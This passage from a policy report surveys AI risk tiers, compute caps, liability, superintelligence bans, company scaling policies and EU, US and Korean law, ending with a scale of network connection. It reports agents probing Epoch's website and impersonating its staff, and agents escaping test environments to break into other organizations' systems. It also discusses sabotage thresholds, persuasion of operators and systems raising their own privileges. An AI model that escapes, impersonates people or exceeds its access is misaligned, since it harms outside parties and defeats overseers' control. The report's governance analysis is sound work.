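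The institute proposes getting around this by deploying ordinary code instead of the neural network. AI systems would write code that does what the network learned to do, and prove that it meets its specification. Aguirre also suggests proving properties of a wrapper, a smaller program that surrounds the model and controls what goes in and out. Such a proof could establish that the power goes off when the operator presses the button, but not that the operator will press it if the model has persuaded them that nothing is wrong.

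Downloadable models pose a separate problem for the kill switch, since anyone who has the weights can run them without it. Aguirre's hardware proposals might solve this by making chips require new permission after a set amount of computation. Withholding permission would then stop the model wherever it was running. This works only if nobody can get enough chips without the feature to run the model.

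Aguirre's own RT3 standard is easier to attempt, but it still calls for a guaranteed bound on risk. If a regulator adopted the nuclear figure of one in a million a year, a developer relying only on accident-free operation would need about 3 million system-years to demonstrate it with 95% confidence (the smallest n for which (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05). Nuclear engineers avoid this by calculating the overall risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network.

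Testing for a limit of one in a thousand would take only about 3,000 system-years, which a developer could reach by running 3,000 copies for a year. But the copies share the same weights, so an unusual situation that makes one fail may make them all fail. If that situation does not come up during the year, the developer learns very little about it from the test.

Agents' recent behavior gives little basis for a guarantee. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents under evaluation by another company probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), refers to "our uncertainties about alignment", which is hard to reconcile with certifying that a model is aligned with human values. For now, either version of RT3 amounts to a ban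 on deploying current agents.

### How close the largest models are to the RT4 cap

In March 2025, Aguirre set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP because that was more than anyone had used to train a model. The highest estimate is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 94% of the cap, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Our World in Data, December 2, 2026, using Epoch AI's database). The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, growing from that estimate to the cap would take about two weeks.

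No model has demonstrably passed the limit, but the estimates are much too rough to show whether any has. Companies usually keep their compute figures secret. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* explains that the developers of several models gave too little information for a direct estimate. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure at all.

GPT-6 Astra could also be over the cap, depending on how its computing is counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes the figures as covering a model's main training and fine-tuning. Aguirre would also count the computing used for any larger model that supplied training data. If OpenAI used AI-written data that took another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce, including the training of the model that wrote it, GPT-6 Astra is already in RT4.

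Outside guesses about the compute used to train Anthropic's models have moved from above the cap to below it. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, put one model at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thought it was probably Claude Mythos 5. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some took considerably less. Nesov responded to the news in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5.0, which is still more than most of this year's Claude models took but well below the cap.

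McCandlish's disclosure undermines the idea that RT4 is the top of a ladder of capability, because a model can have all three properties and still use less than a tenth of the computing that triggers the ban. Aguirre had called compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and meant the cap as a backstop against runaway improvement, not a measure of danger. Anthropic's next large model may be the first to clearly exceed the cap. Nesov guesses that training it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The company has postponed that training to January 2027, a delay announced in the essay covered by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

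The limit on running a model is 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them. Running at full speed, that many chips could train a model up to the training limit of 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 700,000 H100s, seven times the running limit. Whether it breaks the rule depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre describes a system as connected neural networks and other software. By that description, a million unrelated chats are probably separate small systems, but a million agents working on parts of the same job are one large system.

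### Strict liability and its safe harbors

Aguirre expected regulation to come slowly, since the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Liability law could change sooner. Under his plan, building or running a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would legally count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like transporting explosives.

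Liability for harm would then be strict, so a company would pay even if it had been careful. It would also be joint and several, so an injured person could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also halt activities that endanger the public.

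A company escapes strict liability if its system fits any one of five safe harbors:

- The system is weak, roughly meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited scope.
- It is passive, with very little ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- It is small, using at most a tenth of the computing that the caps allow.
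- It is safe, with a proof or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm.

The company then faces ordinary fault-based liability, where the victim has to show that the company was careless. A driverless car is in RT2 but qualifies as narrow. A developer needs a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor to claim most of the harbors, but a credible estimate of a system's computing is enough to claim that it is small.

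The safe harbor for small models is now the weak point of Aguirre's plan. Its training limit is a tenth of the cap, or 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of this year's Claude models are below that. A company could claim the safe harbor for an autonomous, general, expert-level model by filing an estimate, provided the model also stayed under the matching limit on running speed. Aguirre's text does allow a lower threshold. McCandlish has proposed starting regulation at 10²⁵ FLOP, and expects this may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

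Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would keep fault-based liability for everyone. He writes that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Aguirre objects that fault is hard to trace when many parties contribute to a system and nobody fully understands how it works. This seems right for the most capable systems, because a victim can hardly show what a careful developer would have done if the developer can't explain why the model acted as it did.

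Under strict liability, the victim must still prove that the system caused the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for large-scale risks in the long run. Once regulations exist, following them would become the safe harbor. Amodei also wants regulation alongside liability.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

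The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, defines what it would ban by ability instead of computing power. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence could therefore stay illegal without strong public support, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement is only a few sentences long and does not say who would measure ability or enforce the ban.

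Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose mechanisms for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives their reason: if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe."

A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that members comply. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the RT4 cap, but lets people keep using current AI applications that are safe. It also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let developers do more within the same limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers similar treaty language as an illustration, and its writers say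 they are not versed in international law.

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and malicious use. That condition is demanding because a system fully under its owners' control might still start a war. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could raise the compute cap if it judged this safe, for instance once developers could offer provable guarantees. The restrictions could also end if other countries refused to join, since the United States would begin with a pause of its own and warn them that it might lift the pause in that case.

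OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed conditional stops instead of a ban. Laboratories would agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. One measure would be pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit would apply to a model that improved through better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while its finished models became much more capable.

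In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the main objection to all the bans, which applies to any halt. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He favors slowing down, with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

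Aguirre replies that specialized and controllable tools can provide most of the benefits, and that people can wait for the rest but cannot undo a disaster. He admits that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". He understates it when he claims that almost everyone would still benefit, because people who are seriously ill now may not live to see the cures.

The Future of Life Institute replies to the concern about rival states that uncontrollable AI endangers the country that builds it more than any enemy does, so building it first would bring only a brief advantage. This argument holds only if the system is uncontrollable. If Amodei is right that careful developers can keep control, a rival that ignored the ban could gain a lasting lead. The disagreement about bans is therefore largely about whether developers can learn to control these systems in time. Mowshowitz complains that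 Amodei asserts his answer more than he argues for it. The institute is just as brief when it answers the opposite view with "We have no idea how to control it."

Whether a ban is feasible depends on how well inspectors can find hidden training runs, and McCandlish's figures make those runs look harder to find. backslashN called the figures bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, and another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers had assumed. Nesov was less worried, because if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

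A run of that size would occupy 10,000 H100s at full speed for 116 days, by Aguirre's conversion. His plan would require outside permission for any cluster above about 1,000 H100s, so the secret project would be ten times over the threshold. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, that margin would disappear in about two years. An agency could lower the threshold but would then have to monitor many more computers. MIRI's draft would instead restrict research to slow these efficiency gains, but research is harder to police because much of it needs few chips.

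## Capability levels in company policies and in law

Developers work under simpler rules than the Future of Life Institute's tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Lawmakers in Europe, California, New York and South Korea mostly set a training-compute threshold and require companies above it to assess their own risks and report on them. Those companies must also have a safety policy, but they decide most of what goes into it.

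Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The analysis also describes these policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Anthropic: four thresholds and a weaker commitment

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. It has four thresholds:

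- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of known kinds.
- A model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this sort.
- An organization relies heavily on a system and gives it so much access that it could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely.
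- A model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

A model that reaches the first threshold needs the ASL-3 protections. Separate programs called classifiers monitor conversations and block requests for help with weapons. Anthropic exempts only trusted users from these classifiers. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights against theft. It first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the threshold.

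Eight days before that, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people getting access without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a prompt that defeats the safeguards than from theft. The argument is plausible, but a company that writes its own requirements can relax them just before they apply.

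Since October 2024, Anthropic's staff have had to use whatever evidence seems best to argue that a model is well short of a threshold, because fixed tests like the 2023 one for self-copying went out of date and could miss new risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company needs both bodies' approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks.

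The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 divides this commitment into plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

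Once Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, it still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field, or if every competitor at that level has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless rival, where a delay would hurt the company most, though the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause anyway. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That seems right, but a capability threshold with no firm consequence is closer to a reporting rule than to a tier.

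The sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends on a model's access as well as its ability. The same model could be below the threshold when answering questions in a chat window and above it once Anthropic lets the model change the code that trains its successor.

The research threshold has been the hardest to define. A model can meet it by doubling the pace of AI progress, which METR tried to measure, or by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the usual combined gain is 9-fold, and the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

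Outsiders may read the evidence differently from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One definite effect of crossing the research threshold is that Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it publishes with significant redactions.

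### OpenAI: High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises on whether a model has reached a level, and the company's leadership decides.

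In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

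*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized OpenAI for not yet working out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Version 2 of the framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so presumably it decided either that the model fell short of Critical or that new safeguards were sufficient, but nobody could have predicted from the framework which it would decide.

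The 2023 version had four levels, and OpenAI promised not to release anything above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. The second loosens the policy because of the same worry about competitors that Anthropic had.

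OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now deals with it through its usage rules. Autonomy, previously its own category, became a research topic with no binding threshold.

### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated April 17. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes two levels for AI research from the previous version. A model reaches the lower level if its use leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

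Google DeepMind requires stronger protection against theft for a model at one of these levels, and it reviews a safety case before release. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments, because a model that automates research can do damage even if it is never released.

Version 3.1 merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a later addition to its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) also describes new Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed these levels and a higher security standard, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgment.

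The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, treated autonomy as a separate field, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company dropped it the following year. All three companies therefore began with a threshold for autonomy and later gave it up. Anthropic turned its test for self-copying into a "checkpoint" for further study in 2024 because it decided that the abilities it had listed did not justify ASL-3 protection. Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, count autonomy as one of three basic properties. The companies now consider how an autonomous model could do harm, such as through research or sabotage, which gives testers something more specific to measure. But a general agent that uses ordinary tools recklessly may fit none of these categories.

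### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use, so software for hiring or lending faces stricter rules than a spam filter, regardless of how capable either is. It has a separate classification for general-purpose models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

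The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is an exception.

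The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, or weights, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use
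- how many businesses and people in the EU use it

Under the annex, autonomy and access to tools can move a model into a higher class, for example when a small model distilled from a large one can run a browser and a command line. They make little difference for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is already in that class with or without tools. The annex has no rule that reduces the duties for a model without a network connection.

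Developers of models in the class must also test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against intruders. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect.

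A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must define risk tiers based on capabilities they can measure, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code thus makes tiers close to compulsory, but each company sets its own thresholds.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies all have capability thresholds, but the thresholds are hard to compare because they measure the same danger in different units. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress, whereas one of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. METR estimates that work at Anthropic was going about twice as fast. A company working at that pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's test.

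*Risk Tiers* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for standard tiers across the industry so that regulators and companies can compare the risks of different models. Common tiers would also make it harder for a company to change a threshold without others noticing. Agreement would be easiest on biological weapons, where Anthropic and OpenAI already describe a similar potential user, someone with basic technical training. It would be hardest on AI research, where the companies don't yet agree on what to measure.

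### California, New York and South Korea

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, a model is "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

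SB 53 requires a developer to set capability thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be. A developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so violating that policy would not necessarily break the law.

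The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds now matters because, according to McCandlish, most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the California statute's counting method gives the same result, those models are not frontier models in California and Anthropic does not have to issue release reports for them, though it is still a frontier developer if any of its models exceeds the threshold. Any of these Claude models above 10²⁵ FLOP is still in the EU's strictest class.

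New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the rest close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

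South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026. A decree under the Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Developers whose systems meet these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to handle accidents, and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine, for defying an order to correct a violation, is 30 million won (about $20,000). In Europe, by comparison, a company with $20 billion in yearly sales could owe $600 million. The South Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

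### Where law mentions intelligence

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, the setting in which people use it, and the scale of its use. A less capable system that runs a power grid could therefore rank as riskier than a more capable one that recommends films. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

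In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a Department of Energy testing program before deployment. Developers who refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that works autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to have these properties, which is close to Aguirre's wording on autonomy. Because a system only has to match people, this bar is much lower than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a system to significantly outperform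 all humans. But the definition triggers no duty for developers. The department would only have to draw up options for Congress on how to prevent or manage such systems, including nationalization.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four dangerous abilities or uses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards; a risk report every three to six months | None |
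| OpenAI, version 2 | High or Critical ability in three fields | Company leadership | Safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Levels | The company | Security and safety-case reviews | None |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Developer notifies; Commission can designate | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
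| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Developer applies the test | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Developer, under a new state office | Close to California's; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and further conditions | Developer and science ministry | Manage risk throughout the system's life; report to ministry | 30 million won |
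| China Framework 2.0 | Setting, intelligence and scale | Whoever applies the guidance | Recommended safeguards | None |
| US Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Testing before deployment | At least $1 million a day |

None of these rules sorts AI into narrow, general and superhuman levels. The EU and California capability rules apply only to models with some generality, so they don't cover a narrow model such as AlphaFold, however far it surpasses human experts. OpenAI's framework does use the term "superhuman", listing a superhuman research scientist as one sign of Critical self-improvement. Network connection is a factor in Annex XIII and in Anthropic's sabotage threshold, and in both it can only add to a developer's obligations.

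### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. Laws that apply to a model only once it is released do not cover this period, when the model may be helping to build its successor.

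California requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its frontier models, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments. South Korea's law places duties on businesses that develop and provide AI, so it is hard to apply to a model that has not been offered to anyone outside the company. Anthropic's policy covers an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports, and gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis.

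The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, but it applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, including for their own use. A general-purpose model on its own is covered only once the developer has placed it on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, to argue that if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Companies seldom use a model on its own for serious work, because an agent that does research needs tools, computing power and access to code. On this reading, connecting an internal model to these resources also brings it under the Act.

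Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would cover a simple hiring program that a company built for itself but not the most capable general model inside the company.

Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exception for an internal coding agent, but the claim gets weaker as agents write more of the code behind the products it sells.

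The Act also may not cover a laboratory in San Francisco that uses a model only there. Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply if staff in a European office use the system or the research it produces, but concedes that nobody yet knows how regulators and courts will interpret "in the Union".

### The research exemptions

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

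The word "sole" makes the first exemption narrow. A model that a company also plans to sell does not qualify, and the Act distinguishes product-oriented research from scientific research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, work counts as scientific research if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while a pilot plant counts as product development. By analogy, training a small, deliberately deceptive model to study deception would count as scientific research, but using a frontier model to get more computation out of the company's chips would not.

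The analogy works better for purpose than for scale. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts even privately funded, applied research as scientific. Purpose is also hard to define, since a discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later. "Controlled conditions" comes closest to treating isolation as a reason for lighter requirements. Pistillo suggests that the law may be less strict with scientific work because an accident in a properly controlled experiment does less damage.

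The second exemption is central to a dispute about events in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers argue the exemption places testing outside the Act.

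Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned road test of a driverless car much better than an accidental break-in.

The other reply is stronger because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life, which under the Code of Practice includes development before release. If a model escaped during a test and later went on sale, the Commission could ask whether its developer had assessed the risk properly beforehand, without claiming that the test itself was illegal. If the company never released the model or put it to work internally, the exemption would be much harder to overcome.

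The European Commission appears to be following this second approach. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies, its first action under the new powers. On October 9 the Commission convened its panel of scientific experts to discuss models escaping control. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office asked developers whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

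Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies.

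## Isolated, connected and the degrees between

A developer and the EU's AI Office must agree on where a model's environment ends before the developer can tell the Office whether the model is able to break out of it. For a music generator on a laptop, the environment is the laptop. A frontier model runs on thousands of chips that exchange data, so its environment is the whole cluster, along with the storage and software its operators set aside for it. A connection is any path along which data can pass between a model's environment and a computer outside it.

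Network connection is a property of an installation, not of a model. One copy of a model may run on a machine with no network connection while another copy, with the same weights, answers a company's email. A rule based on connection therefore has to specify which installation it covers and what happens if someone later connects that installation to a network.

### Five steps from sealed to acting

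To place an installation on a scale, an inspector needs to know what data can come in, what can go out, and whether anything that goes out can change the computer that receives it.

| Step | What can cross the boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physically isolated | Only what people read or carry | A music generator on a laptop with no network hardware |
| 2. Internal network | Data to and from the organization's own computers | A model that summarizes patient records on a hospital network with no internet link |
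| 3. Filtered access | Requests to a short list of approved outside addresses | A coding agent that can download software libraries from one site |
| 4. Open reading | Requests to any public website, without logging in or submitting anything | A research assistant that searches the web and writes summaries |
| 5. Acting through accounts and tools | Messages, payments and changes to outside systems | An agent with an email address, a bank card and a cloud account |

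A laptop with its wireless switched off in the settings is isolated but not air-gapped, and anyone using it can switch the wireless back on. An internal network is not fully closed if any machine on it also connects to the internet. If one computer in the hospital has such a connection, the model may be able to send data out through it.

At step 3, how connected the coding agent is depends on which sites are on the approved list. If an approved site accepts uploads as well as downloads, the agent can publish there, which puts it at step 5.

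Open reading also involves sending data, because a system has to request each page, and the address in that request can carry text to the site's owner. An assistant that searches for a patient's name and diagnosis has disclosed both. Some links also trigger an action, such as canceling a subscription, as soon as a program opens them.

At step 5, a system can use its access to get more access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials. Such a system could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

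The scale measures a system's reach, not how much harm it could do. A program that runs a water plant's pumps over an internal network could hurt more people than an assistant that can read the whole web. The scale also leaves out machinery, although an air-gapped robot arm can still injure someone.

### Release, autonomy and permission

Release type determines who can use a model, and connection determines what the model can reach. People often confuse the two by treating "unreleased" as if it meant "offline". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it, and notes that the internal version may have different safeguards, affordances and permissions from the one customers get. An unreleased model that edits its developer's code and rents servers is at step 5, while a model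 that anyone can download may run at step 1 on an offline laptop.

Release does affect who chooses the step. A company that hosts its model can decide which tools to attach. Once it publishes the weights, each user decides separately, and the company can no longer promise that the model will stay below step 5.

Autonomy is also separate from connection. A program on a sealed machine could spend a week searching for a mathematical proof without human input, while a shopping assistant connected to a hundred stores could wait for its owner to approve every click. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists autonomy and external access as separate risk factors, and adds that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. A regulator who restricted only autonomous systems would therefore miss some dangerous connected ones.

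Permission is the hardest of the three to separate from connection. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world, such as internet access. A permission authorizes a system to use an affordance in a certain way. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. A system can also have permission to publish but be unable to reach the site.

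It matters how an operator enforces a permission. An instruction not to publish works only if the agent follows it, whereas a login that cannot publish blocks any attempt unless the agent finds a flaw in the site. The *Playbook* uses "permission" for both, but an inspector should distinguish them. An agent with a full login belongs at step 5 regardless of its instructions, while one with a read-only login is much closer to step 4.

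### What a system can do and what it can reach

The *Playbook* builds on earlier work at Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) starts from the harm an AI system might do and works backward through its causes. Harm comes from what the system does, which depends on its abilities, its tendencies and the affordances available to it. The abilities and tendencies come from training, which depends on data, computing power and the developer's decisions. Auditors can look for problems at each point in this chain, but affordances are unusually convenient to address because people can change them without altering the model.

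Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more.

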